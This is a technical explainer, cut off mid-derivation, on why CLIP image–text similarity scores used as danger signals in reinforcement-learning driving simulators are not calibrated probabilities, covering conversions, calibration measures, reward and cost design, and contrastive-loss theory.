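# Can zero-shot image–text similarity scores be trusted as probabilities of danger?

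## How does an image–text similarity become a number that looks like a probability?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a model OpenAI published in 2021, takes an image and a piece of text and returns a score for how well they match. People use it to recognise things in pictures without first collecting labelled examples of them. To check whether a photograph shows a dog, they compare it with the sentence "a photo of a dog" and with similar sentences about other things it might show, such as cats or horses. Researchers call this zero-shot use and call each sentence a prompt.

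A prompt can describe danger, so a researcher can compare a frame from a car's camera with "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" and turn the similarity into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers have used such danger scores to train simulated driving systems, as a reward, a cost or a weight. Some papers describe the scores as the probability that a frame is dangerous or shows an accident, which is a strong claim because the scores are derived from a measure of how well a caption fits a picture.

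### What CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet and trained two networks together. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. Once both vectors are scaled to length 1, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

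Training went through the data in batches of 32,768 pairs. For every image in a batch, the task was to pick out its own text from among all 32,768. The cosines enter this task through a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p(\text{text}_j \mid \text{image}_i)=\frac{\exp(\cos(\text{image}_i,\text{text}_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\cos(\text{image}_i,\text{text}_k)/\tau)}$$

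Training raises this value for the text that came with the image. A second term does the same in the other direction, from text to image.

τ is the temperature. Dividing by a small τ magnifies the differences between cosines. CLIP needs this because two cosines can differ by at most 2, so at τ = 1 the right text could never score more than about 0.02% against 32,767 other texts. Radford and colleagues trained τ along with the rest of the model, starting from 0.07, and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 because larger values made training unstable. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that τ converged to 0.01, the value at which 1/τ reaches the cap.

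During training, CLIP computes the probability that a given text, out of the texts in the batch, is the one that came with a given image.

Zero-shot classification replaces the batch of captions with a list of prompts, one per label, and runs the same softmax with the same τ. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, Radford and colleagues got 76.2% of the labels right this way without using any of its training images. They also found that averaging over different wordings helped, and for ImageNet they combined 80 phrasings of each label.

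That accuracy is not evidence about the probabilities. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) leaves τ out of its decision rule, which picks the label whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity with the image. A classifier with τ = 0.01 therefore makes the same choices as one with τ = 1 and has the same accuracy, but it assigns very different probabilities to those choices.

### Four ways to make a danger score

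A frame might have a cosine similarity of 0.26 with a danger prompt and 0.24 with a safe prompt. At least four methods in the literature turn these similarities into a danger score, and they give different results.

| Conversion | Setting | Danger score |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled cosine, (cos + 1)/2 | none | 0.63 |
| Softmax over one safe and one danger prompt | τ = 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Softmax over one safe and one danger prompt | τ = 1 | 0.505 |
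| Softmax mass pooled over the danger prompts | four danger prompts at 0.26, one safe prompt at 0.24, τ = 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Sigmoid of the prompt margin | steepness 143, centre 0.0223 | 0.998 |

The simplest conversion rescales the similarity from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, apply it to frames from a simulated race track, averaging over four danger prompts to get a cost and over four safe prompts to get a reward. The example frame has a danger score of 0.63 and, by the same formula, a safety score of 0.62. These cannot both be probabilities, because the probabilities of danger and safety would have to add up to 1, and the scores add up to 1.25. There is nothing wrong with using them as two separate signals, which Tetteh and Fleming do on purpose because reward and cost are separate quantities in their kind of training.

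**Two-prompt softmax.** This is ordinary zero-shot classification with two labels, and it does add up to 1. With only two prompts the formula shrinks to

$$p(\text{danger})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(0.26-0.24)/\tau)}$$

At τ = 0.01, the exponent is −2 and the result is 0.88. At 0.07, where CLIP's training started, the result is 0.57, and at τ = 1 it is 0.505. The frame, the model and the sentences are the same in all three cases. CLIP arrived at 0.01 by training to match captions to images in very large batches, and there is no particular reason why that value should scale similarity differences correctly for a question with two answers.

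The probability depends only on the difference between the cosines, so a picture of a bowl of soup with cosines of 0.16 and 0.14 would also come out as 88% dangerous. The softmax divides the total probability among the prompts on the list, even when none of them fits the picture.

**Pooling.** *Reading Risk* (Avena, Couto and Costa) scores dashcam videos with MobileCLIP, a lightweight relative of CLIP. It runs one softmax over three groups of prompts (accidents, low-risk situations and safe driving) and calls the sum of the accident prompts' shares the accident probability. Describing danger in many ways is sensible because accidents look very different from each other, but the sum also depends on how many prompts each group has. If an image is equally similar to four accident prompts and one safe prompt, its accident probability is 0.8, even though it matches neither group better. In the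 worked example, four danger prompts against one safe prompt give 0.97, and one danger prompt against four safe ones gives 0.65. Adding accident prompts therefore tends to raise the score of every frame.

**Sigmoid of the margin.** The prompt margin is the mean similarity to the safe prompts minus the mean similarity to the danger prompts, here −0.02. A sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, with one parameter *s* for steepness and another, *c*, for the margin at which the output is one half:

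$$p(\text{danger})=\sigma(-s\,(m-c))$$

With *s* = 100 and *c* = 0, the sigmoid is equivalent to the two-prompt softmax at τ = 0.01 and gives the same 0.88, but both parameters can be adjusted. Tetteh and Fleming state that the sigmoid models the probability that a frame is dangerous. They set *c* to the median margin and *s* from the spread of margins in a buffer of frames from a randomly acting driver, without using labels for which frames were dangerous. The values 143 and 0.0223 in the table come from one level of the race track, and they raise the example frame's score from 0.88 to 0.998.

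The printed formula also appears to have a sign error. If the plus sign marks the safe prompts, as it does in the rest of the paper, the stated probability of danger rises as a frame becomes more similar to the safe prompts. This did not affect training, because the method used only |2σ − 1|, which measures how far the sigmoid is from one half. That quantity serves as a confidence gate, a weight near 0 for margins close to *c* and near 1 for margins far from it in either direction. A later paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), drops the probabilistic reading and calls the gate "a confidence magnitude, not a probability of safety". It also corrects the earlier description of *c* as a maximum-likelihood estimate, since *c* is the median of a set of unlabelled margins.

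The same frame can therefore get danger scores from 0.505 to 0.998, depending on choices that have nothing to do with the road. The scores fall between 0 and 1 because of the arithmetic used to compute them. A sigmoid, for example, maps any real number into that range, whatever the number measures.

### Why the cosines sit so close together

A cosine as low as 0.26 is typical for a good match, and so is a competing score as close as 0.24. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) compared generated pictures of construction hazards with text descriptions. Across 22,200 pairs in which the text belonged to a different picture, the mean cosine was 0.178, with a standard deviation of 0.044. The mean for matching pairs was only 1.48 standard deviations higher, or about 0.24. *Modest-Align* (2025) examined image–text pairs from four datasets and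 found that CLIP scores, expressed as cosine times 100, clustered around 30.

Driving frames vary even less, presumably because one frame of a track looks much like the next. Over 179,672 steps on the simulated race track, the rescaled danger score in Tetteh and Fleming's later paper had a mean of 0.6257, a standard deviation of 0.0065 and a minimum of 0.594. The corresponding cosines had a mean of about 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.013 and a minimum of about 0.19. Their method compares the average score with a danger threshold of 0.5, the midpoint of the 0-to-1 scale. This threshold corresponds to a cosine of 0, and every frame scored well above it.

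The training formula explains much of this. Adding 0.1 to every cosine in a batch leaves the softmax unchanged, because the extra factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. The loss therefore depends on how far the right text's cosine exceeds those of the wrong texts, and does not directly constrain the overall level. The lead does not have to be large, either. If all 32,767 wrong texts had the same cosine, then at τ = 0.01 a lead of 0.10 would give the right text a probability of about 40%, and a lead of 0.15 would give it 99%. There is thus little pressure to spread the cosines over more of the available range. This is a particular problem for the rescaled score, (cos + 1)/2, because it depends on the overall level and halves the differences between cosines.

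*Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that image–text models place image vectors and text vectors in two separate regions, a pattern now called the modality gap. If all the image vectors lie in one narrow cone and all the text vectors in another, the angle between any image and any text is mostly the angle between the two cones, whatever the image shows or the text describes.

Researchers still disagree about why the gap arises. *Mind the Gap* traced it to the random initialisation of the two networks, which puts their outputs in different cones, and to training, which then preserves the distance. Low temperatures and mismatched pairs encourage this. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an idealised case without those factors, still found a gap, and attributed it to contrastive training itself. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* similarly hypothesises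 that moving images and texts apart can be enough to lower the loss. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training and an information bias in the training data, and notes that most of the evidence comes from small numbers of pairs.

For a danger score, whether the gap can be closed matters more than what causes it, and closing it seems possible. *Cross the Gap* (2025) did so by fine-tuning a CLIP model at τ = 1 instead of 0.01, but reports that higher training temperatures lower performance on the tasks people want the model for.

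Only very small differences remain useful. In 2,400 frames from twelve evaluation videos, Tetteh and Fleming found a positive prompt margin on every frame, with median margins between 0.011 and 0.046 across settings. Dividing by 0.01 stretches these medians into danger scores between 0.25 and 0.01. *Vision and Language* (2026), which screens road video for hazards, picks the best-performing alarm threshold by searching in steps of 0.001, rather than reading the stretched margin as a probability.

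### What a probability of danger would have to do

A danger score is calibrated if each value matches the fraction of frames with that score that are dangerous. For example, about one in ten frames scored 0.1 should turn out to be dangerous, and about nine in ten frames scored 0.9. Checking this requires defining "dangerous" (for example, as a collision within the next two seconds) and then finding out which frames meet the definition, and none of the four conversions includes either step.

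With labels in hand, the usual check is to sort the frames into groups with similar scores and compare each group's mean score with the share of its frames that were dangerous. Here is an invented case with 1,000 frames, of which 60 are dangerous:

| Frames | Mean danger score | Dangerous frames | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
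| 100 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 28 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

A reliability diagram plots each group's mean score on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A calibrated score follows the diagonal. All four points here fall below it, so the score overstates the danger in every group, and most in the highest-scoring one.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

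$$\text{ECE}=0.6\times0.08+0.2\times0.25+0.1\times0.40+0.1\times0.62=0.20$$

Work on image classification, such as *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), usually compares the model's confidence in its top label with the fraction of those labels that were correct. For danger, it makes more sense to use the danger score itself, as in the table. With either score, the ECE is an average, so it can hide a large gap in a small group of frames. The 100 frames with a score of 0.90 are the ones on which a driving system would act, but their gap of 0.62 has only a tenth of the weight.

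Calibration differs from discrimination, which is a score's ability to rank dangerous frames above safe ones. The common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous frame has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that safe frames tend to score higher than dangerous ones. If all the frames in each row of the table share the same score, the AUC is 0.78, so the score ranks frames fairly well even though it is badly wrong as a probability.

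Either property can exist without the other. If all 1,000 frames score 0.06, the ECE is zero because 6% of them are dangerous, but the AUC is 0.5 because the score can't distinguish one frame from another. If the 60 dangerous frames instead score 0.63 and the other 940 score 0.62, the AUC is a perfect 1. But in a reliability diagram, all the frames fall in one group with a mean score of 0.62 and an observed share of dangerous frames of 0.06, so the ECE is 0.56.

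Changing τ in the two-prompt softmax never changes the order of the frames, so the AUC is the same at every temperature and cannot be used to tell whether 0.88 or 0.505 was the better number for the example frame. Choosing between them requires labelled outcomes, which temperature scaling uses to fit τ after training.

Measurements from the race track support the same point, though less clearly. The simulator recorded contact in 83 of 25,000 frames on one level. Tetteh and Fleming fitted their confidence gate's parameters to the same frames, and the gate ranked those with contact above the others with a respectable AUC of 0.82. But when they used the gate as an alarm, fewer than 2% of the frames that triggered it involved contact.

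The rescaled danger score does worse as a probability. It averaged 0.63 on a more crowded level of the track, where the simulator recorded contact in 269 of a separate sample of 25,000 frames, or 1.1%. Some gap is reasonable because contact is a narrower event than danger. But a score that hardly moves from 0.63 can only be calibrated for a condition that holds in about 63% of frames. "About to crash into the barrier" is certainly not that condition, and it is hard to think of one on this track that would be.

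## How are these scores used in training, and which uses need a true probability?

Most systems that use danger scores are trained with reinforcement learning. A policy, the program that chooses actions, drives in a simulator and receives a number called the reward after every step. Training changes the policy so that it collects more reward over an episode, one run from start to finish.

A reward for good driving is difficult to write as a formula, and asking people to rate the driving is expensive. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP to score frames of a simulated humanoid robot instead. The only instruction written for each task was a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot trained for 10 million steps per task, which produced far too many frames to label by hand, and it learned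 five of the eight tasks.

In many driving simulators, the penalty for a collision is zero until the car touches something. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming argue that this is too late at racing speed, and that a camera frame may show the barrier well before contact. They therefore wrote their danger prompts with "about to crash" rather than "has crashed". The CLIP score also needs no labels, CLIP encodes the prompts only once, and the finished policy drives without CLIP.

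The timing argument is a little weaker than it sounds, because reinforcement learning usually trains a second network alongside the policy to predict future cost from the current state. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge in their later paper that this network can attribute the cost of a collision to the moments before it. A visual warning would therefore mostly reduce how much experience training needs, which would still be valuable because that experience consists of crashes.

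### From a sentence to a reward

Rocamonde and colleagues call their method VLM-RM, short for "vision-language model as reward model". In its basic form, the reward is the cosine similarity between the current frame's image vector **v** and the goal sentence's text vector **g**.

Much of an image vector has nothing to do with the goal. Goal-baseline regularisation tries to remove the irrelevant part with a second sentence that describes the ordinary scene, here "a humanoid robot", whose text vector is **b**. The method draws a line *L* through **b** and **g**, moves the image vector some of the way towards its nearest point on that line, and measures how far the result is from the goal:

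$$R=1-\tfrac12\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf v+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf v-\mathbf g\big\rVert^2$$

At α = 0 this is the plain cosine again, because ½‖**v** − **g**‖² = 1 − cos(**v**, **g**) for vectors of length 1. At α = 1 only the position along the line counts. If 0 stands for the baseline and 1 for the goal, a little algebra gives that position as

$$t=\frac12+\frac{\cos(\mathbf v,\mathbf g)-\cos(\mathbf v,\mathbf b)}{\lVert\mathbf g-\mathbf b\rVert^2}$$

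so the frame now affects the reward only through the difference between its two similarities. Rocamonde and colleagues treat α as a setting to tune, since the line may miss something that matters for the task.

Kneeling looks much the same every time, which makes it a good goal sentence. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, argue that "drive safely" is a bad one because there are endless ways to drive safely, whereas a collision is easy to picture. They reward the car for being unlike a collision:

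$$r_t=1-\cos(\text{observation}_t,\ \text{"a collision is happening"})$$

They built versions for images, video and text. For images and video, they changed the sentence to "White car collides with a blue car." and replaced the simulator's coloured rectangles with pictures of cars, so that the frames looked more like the pretrained models' training data. The text version uses no images. It calculates the time to a collision from the simulator's distance and speed data, a template turns this into a sentence, and a language model compares that sentence with the goal.

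Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, use a positive and a negative goal together, "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "two cars have collided with each other on the road". Their score is a weighted difference:

$$R=\beta\cos(\text{image},\text{positive})-(1-\beta)\cos(\text{image},\text{negative})$$

They set β to ½, which makes the score half the prompt margin. (*Seeing Before Colliding* describes this as a softmax over the prompts, but the formula in *VLM-RL* contains no softmax, and Tetteh and Fleming describe it correctly in their later paper.)

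Huang and colleagues then clip the score to the range from −0.03 to 0, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and multiply it by the maximum speed to get a target speed. The car's reward increases as its speed gets closer to the target, with further factors for lane position, heading and stability. For example, a frame with a similarity of 0.24 to the positive goal and 0.26 to the negative one has a score of −0.01, which rescales to 0.67, so the target is two thirds of the maximum speed.

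Huang and colleagues also give a theorem stating that a policy that maximises the weighted difference achieves the desired driving behaviour and avoids the undesirable kind. The theorem assumes that the image and text vectors "accurately capture the semantic content of observations and language goals". Under that assumption, the proof shows that a state with a larger difference earns a larger reward, but this is already true by their definition of the reward, so the theorem's conclusion about safety rests entirely on the assumption.

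The proof also has a smaller gap. The theorem states that similarity to the negative goal will fall, but maximising the difference between the two similarities doesn't guarantee this. If similarity to the positive goal rises from 0.24 to 0.30 while similarity to the negative goal, a collision, rises from 0.26 to 0.28, the reward still increases.

*CLIP-RLDrive* (Doroudian and Taghavifar, 2024) is the one method here that isn't zero-shot, because it first tunes the upper layer of CLIP on 500 frames of a road intersection, each paired with an instruction. During policy training, the tuned model compares the current frame with texts for the three available actions (slow down, keep the speed, speed up) and suggests one. The policy gets the simulator's ordinary reward, plus 1.2 times the cosine similarity if it picks the suggested action.

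### A separate cost, and a gate

In all of these designs, enough reward from elsewhere can offset some danger. Constrained reinforcement learning is meant to prevent this by counting danger as a cost, separate from reward. The policy maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost per episode, *J*<sub>C</sub>, within a budget *d*. On Tetteh and Fleming's race track, each step in contact with an obstacle costs 1 and the budget is 25, so the car may average up to 25 steps in contact per 1,000-step episode.

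PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm for such problems, trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost. It raises the multiplier λ when the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the average is under.

Tetteh and Fleming's method, VLM-Safe-RL, adds CLIP scores to both accounts. The safe prompts give a reward score *r*<sub>vlm</sub> and the danger prompts a cost score *c*<sub>vlm</sub>, both rescaled cosines. In the version that Tetteh and Fleming set out in their later paper, the reward at each step is

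$$\tilde r=r+0.1\,\kappa\,r_{\text{vlm}},\qquad \kappa=\big|\,2\sigma(s(m-c))-1\,\big|$$

where *m* is the prompt margin and κ is the confidence gate. The multiplier rises or falls with the sign of

$$g=(J_C-d)+\eta_2\,(\bar c_{\text{vlm}}-\theta)$$

where the barred score is the average danger score over a training epoch, η₂ is 0.01 and the danger threshold θ is 0.5. Setting η₂ to zero gives ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. The environment's own cost stays as it was.

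Tetteh and Fleming originally called the gate Bayes-optimal, which would be a fair description if the sigmoid gave the true probability of danger, *p*. Only then would |2*p* − 1| be the gap between the probabilities of "dangerous" and "safe", and 1 − κ be twice the chance that the likelier answer is wrong.

At the default settings, *s* = 100 and *c* = 0, frames with margins of −0.02 and +0.02 both get a κ of 0.76, even though the first looks more like danger and the second more like safety. The reward score hardly varies either. If each frame has similarities of 0.24 and 0.26, but in opposite order, the bonuses are 0.047 and 0.048.

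### What each use can tolerate

The methods use CLIP's output as a reward, a cost signal and a weight. Because the output is between 0 and 1 and is called danger, people may also be tempted to add a rule that stops the car when the score exceeds some threshold. Each of these uses can work despite some errors in the score.

| Use of the score | Errors that do no harm | Errors that do harm |
|---|---|---|
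| The whole reward, fixed episode length | Constant offset, positive factor | Curved distortion |
| The whole reward, episodes that can end early | Positive factor | Constant offset, curved distortion |
| Cost counted against a budget | Errors that cancel in the average | Wrong overall level |
| Stopping threshold | Errors that don't cross the threshold | Errors that do |
| Loss weight | Positive factor | Constant offset, curved distortion |

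Start with a reward that is too high by a constant *k* at every step, in episodes that always last *T* steps. Future rewards usually count for less by a factor γ per step, so the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(r_t+k)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+k\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Doubling every reward doesn't change that either, provided no other reward is combined with it. VLM-RM's humanoid trained in episodes of exactly 100 steps, so it makes no difference there that CLIP's cosines are around 0.25 rather than around 0.

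Rocamonde and colleagues compare reward models using the EPIC distance. When the robot either reaches the goal or doesn't, this distance depends only on the correlation between the reward and the true labels, so it too stays the same if the reward is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. A low EPIC distance is therefore evidence that CLIP separates kneeling from not kneeling, but it doesn't show whether a cosine of 0.25 means anything by itself.

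The constant starts to matter once a crash can end the episode, because it adds *k* for every step the car survives (ignoring discounting), and the number of steps depends on the policy. In LORD, a frame with a similarity of 0.25 earns 0.75, so a car that survives 30 such steps collects 22.5, and one that crashes after 10 collects 7.5. If we drop the 1 from LORD's formula and use minus the similarity as the reward, the ranking of frames stays the same, but surviving all 30 steps earns −7.5 and crashing after 10 earns −2.5, so the reward now favors crashing early.

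Ye and colleagues trained one policy on a constant reward for surviving, with no pretrained model. It matched the success rate of the image version of LORD in two of three traffic settings. In the densest traffic, it succeeded in 9 of 17 test runs, compared with 11 for the image version. The video version succeeded in 14, so the similarities may have helped there. But a good part of what LORD taught its policies seems to have been that staying alive is rewarded.

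Rocamonde and colleagues used CartPole as one of their test tasks. In it, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the episode normally ends when the pole falls. They removed that ending condition because any positive reward, however meaningless, would otherwise have taught the agent to balance.

A reward given at every step can also encourage delay. In CLIP-RLDrive, the simulator gives 2 points for reaching the destination, which ends the episode. At a similarity of 0.3, following CLIP's suggestion adds 0.36 per step, so six more steps of agreement add more than arriving does. In tests with one other vehicle on the road, Doroudian and Taghavifar found that the CLIP bonus made one algorithm run out of time in 54% of runs, compared with none without it. The other algorithm never ran out of time, so the incentive to delay can't be the whole explanation. They mention an older experiment, in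 which a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles instead of heading for its goal, as a warning about extra rewards.

Curved distortions are harder to spot because they can leave the ranking of frames intact. Imagine a car that can either follow a lorry, with an accident risk of 0.30, or overtake, which is equally likely to lead to a risk of 0.05 or 0.65. Overtaking has an average risk of 0.35, so following is safer. Now suppose that the danger score rises steeply and then flattens out:

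| Situation | True risk | Danger score |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking goes well | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Following the lorry | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Overtaking goes badly | 0.65 | 0.97 |

The score puts the three situations in the right order, so its AUC could be excellent. But its average is 0.585 for overtaking and 0.90 for following, so a policy trained to minimise it will overtake. Reinforcement learning optimises an average, and only a linear rescaling of the scores is guaranteed to keep their averages in the same order.

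A reward for safety therefore has to be a linear function of the risk, such as a calibrated probability or three times that probability. The rescaled cosine is linear in the cosine, but this helps only if the cosine is linear in the risk, and nothing in CLIP's training makes it so.

Some rewards also depend, less obviously, on the score's absolute level. In *VLM-RL*, Huang and colleagues convert the score into a target speed using fixed limits of −0.03 and 0. If a new camera or a new prompt moved the score by 0.01, the target would move by a third of the maximum speed. In each of the twelve evaluation videos that Tetteh and Fleming sampled, the median prompt margin was positive, so this conversion would set full speed for at least half of the sampled frames in each video. Tetteh and Fleming used different prompts and simulators, so their result doesn't count against Huang and colleagues'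 settings, but it does mean someone has to refit the limits for each new set-up.

### What a budget needs

On the race track, the budget is the number of steps the agent may spend in contact with an obstacle. Summing a calibrated per-step probability of contact over an episode gives the expected number of such steps, which we can compare directly with the budget of 25.

CLIP's danger score is far above that scale. It averaged 0.624 in Tetteh and Fleming's runs on the most crowded level, or 624 over 1,000 steps. Even the lowest value they recorded on any frame, 0.594, would add up to 594. If we counted the score toward the budget instead of contact, no policy could stay under 25, even one that kept the car parked.

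Mixing the score into the real cost with a small weight doesn't help much. At any weight above 25/594, or about 0.042, the score uses up the whole budget before the car has touched anything. Tetteh and Fleming tried this kind of mixture in their first paper, and in one comparison it led to more catastrophes than using no CLIP score. They attributed this to noisy frames, but depending on the weight, the constant part of the score could have had the same effect without any noise.

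For a budget, the score only has to be right on average, since errors in opposite directions can cancel, but this must hold for every policy that training might reach. A score that is right on average over a clumsy driver's frames may be off for a careful driver, who spends the episode in different places.

VLM-Safe-RL avoids the problem of the 624 because its danger score enters only the formula for *g*, but there the score has the opposite problem of too little effect. *J*<sub>C</sub> is a count that can reach 1,000, while the average danger score lies between 0 and 1. With η₂ = 0.01 and θ = 0.5, the CLIP term is at most 0.005, even if every frame gets a danger score of 1. At the recorded average it is 0.00124. An active multiplier settles where *g* is zero, so adding CLIP tightens the budget from 25 steps in contact to 24.99876.

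### Why an averaged score may only change the budget

A larger η₂ would give the score more influence, but that influence might not require CLIP. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) prove in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* that, under a certain condition, adding a score to the cost has the same effect as changing the budget.

For a policy π, let *J*<sub>C</sub>(π) be the expected true cost per episode and *J*<sub>U</sub>(π) the expected total of the added score, and let *w* > 0 be the weight on the score. The condition is that there are two constants *a* and *b* with

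$$J_U(\pi)=a\,J_C(\pi)+b\quad\text{for every policy }\pi,\qquad\text{and}\quad 1+wa>0$$

In other words, the average score is an affine (straight-line) function of the average true cost. The claim is that the combined constraint then allows exactly the same policies as a constraint on the true cost alone with another budget:

$$J_C(\pi)+w\,J_U(\pi)\le d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad J_C(\pi)\le\frac{d-wb}{1+wa}$$

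To prove it, substitute the condition into the left-hand side:

$$J_C+w\,(a\,J_C+b)=(1+wa)\,J_C+wb$$

This is at most *d* exactly when (1 + *wa*)*J*<sub>C</sub> is at most *d* − *wb*. Since 1 + *wa* is positive, dividing by it preserves the inequality and gives the right-hand side. The reward hasn't changed, so the best allowed policy is also the same.

A constant score of 0.624 satisfies the condition with *a* = 0 and *b* = 624. A weight of 0.01 then reduces a budget of 25 to 18.76, and a weight of 0.05 reduces it to −6.2, which no policy can meet. A perfect detector of contact also satisfies the condition, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. At a weight of 1, it halves the budget to 12.5, which an engineer could do by setting the budget directly.

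The proof is two lines of algebra, but the condition is hard to meet because it must hold for every policy, including those that training never tries. The paper states the condition for occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Tetteh and Fleming did not test whether their scores meet it, and they present the result as a way such methods can fail.

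A score can break this condition. For example, two policies may make the same number of contacts, while one keeps brushing past barriers and the other keeps its distance. If the first has the higher average danger score, no straight line can connect score and cost. The combined constraint could then rule out the reckless policy and allow the careful one, which changing the budget could not do. Proponents hope for this result, so the proposition is an argument against them only if the average score does track the average cost.

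The condition also concerns only which policy is best, and training might still reach that policy by a different route. If the score is part of the cost at every step, the network that predicts future cost can learn when the score is high. In VLM-Safe-RL the network cannot learn this, because the multiplier receives only the average score for an epoch of 20,000 steps, and shuffling the frames within the epoch would not change that average. A high score just before a collision therefore counts as much as one just after it, and Tetteh and Fleming point out that this would be true of a perfect detector too.

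### Stopping thresholds and loss weights

None of the five methods stops the car on the strength of a CLIP score, but a probability of danger would be very useful for that. Say a frame is dangerous with probability *p*, a needless stop costs *F*, and driving on into danger costs *M*. If correct decisions cost nothing, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and driving on has an expected cost of *pM*. Stopping is better when

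$$pM>(1-p)F,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

The car should stop when the probability of danger reaches a threshold equal to the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is 1%. A car that treated the rescaled cosine as a probability would never start moving, because even the lowest-scoring recorded frame scored 0.594.

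If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2. In the invented table of 1,000 frames used earlier to illustrate calibration, three groups totaling 400 frames have scores above 0.2, but only the group with a score of 0.90 has a true share of dangerous frames above 0.2.

| Rule | Needless stops | Missed dangerous frames | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the score exceeds 0.2 | 352 | 12 | 400 |
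| Stop when the true share exceeds 0.2 | 72 | 32 | 200 |

Trusting the score doubles the cost, even though its AUC is a fairly good 0.78. To avoid this, the score only had to be on the correct side of 0.2 for each group. But engineers who want to set the threshold from the costs, and adjust it when the costs change, need a score that is correct at any threshold they might use.

With labelled frames, one can choose a threshold without true probabilities by trying many and keeping the one whose errors do the least harm, as *Vision and Language* did for its hazard alarm. The scores only need to rank the frames well by danger. The chosen threshold is specific to one camera, one set of prompts and one share of dangerous frames, so someone has to search again when any of these changes.

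A loss weight determines how much each frame counts when a model learns from a set of examples. If frame *i* has a loss *L*<sub>i</sub> (the size of the model's error on it) and a weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, training minimises

$$\frac{\sum_i w_iL_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Multiplying every weight by the same number changes nothing, because the number cancels, but the ratios between weights have to be right. If one frame has a 1% chance of being dangerous and another has a 50% chance, weighting by danger should make the second count 50 times as much. Rescaled cosines of 0.62 and 0.63 would make it count only 1.6% more. The large constant in the score, which was harmless in a reward with fixed episodes, makes the weights nearly equal here.

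The temperature also matters a great deal here. In the two-prompt softmax, halving τ squares the odds of danger. Two frames with scores of 0.1 and 0.01 differ by a factor of 10, but after halving τ, their scores are about 0.012 and 0.0001, which differ by a factor of about 120. Someone who picks a temperature without labels therefore unknowingly chooses how much the rare alarming frames will dominate training.

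VLM-Safe-RL's gate weights a reward bonus rather than a loss. The bonus competes with the reward for driving, so the overall size of the weights matters as well as the ratios between frames' weights. Those ratios depend heavily on the centre *c*. At the default settings, a frame with a margin of 0.04 gets 1.3 times the weight of a frame with a margin of 0.02. Moving *c* to 0.0223, the median margin on one level of the race track, raises that ratio to 6.2 if the steepness stays the same.

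## Why would even a perfectly trained model not give the probability of danger?

If CLIP had unlimited data and training brought its loss as low as any model's could go, its scores would have an exact meaning. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) derived this meaning in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* for InfoNCE, the loss that CLIP later used in a two-sided form. Their models had to recognise, for instance, the true continuation of a sound recording among false ones, but the same reasoning works for images and captions.

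### What the best possible score measures

Take an image *x* and *N* captions. One of them comes from the captions that accompany this image, with distribution *p*(*y*|*x*), and the rest come at random from the pile of all captions, with distribution *p*(*y*). Any of the *N* is equally likely to be the true one at the start, so Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is caption *i*:

$$P(i\mid x)=\frac{p(y_i\mid x)\prod_{l\ne i}p(y_l)}{\sum_j p(y_j\mid x)\prod_{l\ne j}p(y_l)}=\frac{p(y_i\mid x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_j p(y_j\mid x)/p(y_j)}$$

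The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by the product of all the *p*(*y*<sub>l</sub>). No model can achieve a lower loss than one that outputs these probabilities. CLIP's softmax has the same form, with exp(cos/τ) in place of the ratio, so for any number of wrong captions, the loss is lowest when exp(cos/τ) is proportional to *p*(*y*|*x*)/*p*(*y*).

The ratio is how many times more often the image and the caption occur together than they would if someone shuffled all the captions. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, state the result for CLIP's two-sided loss:

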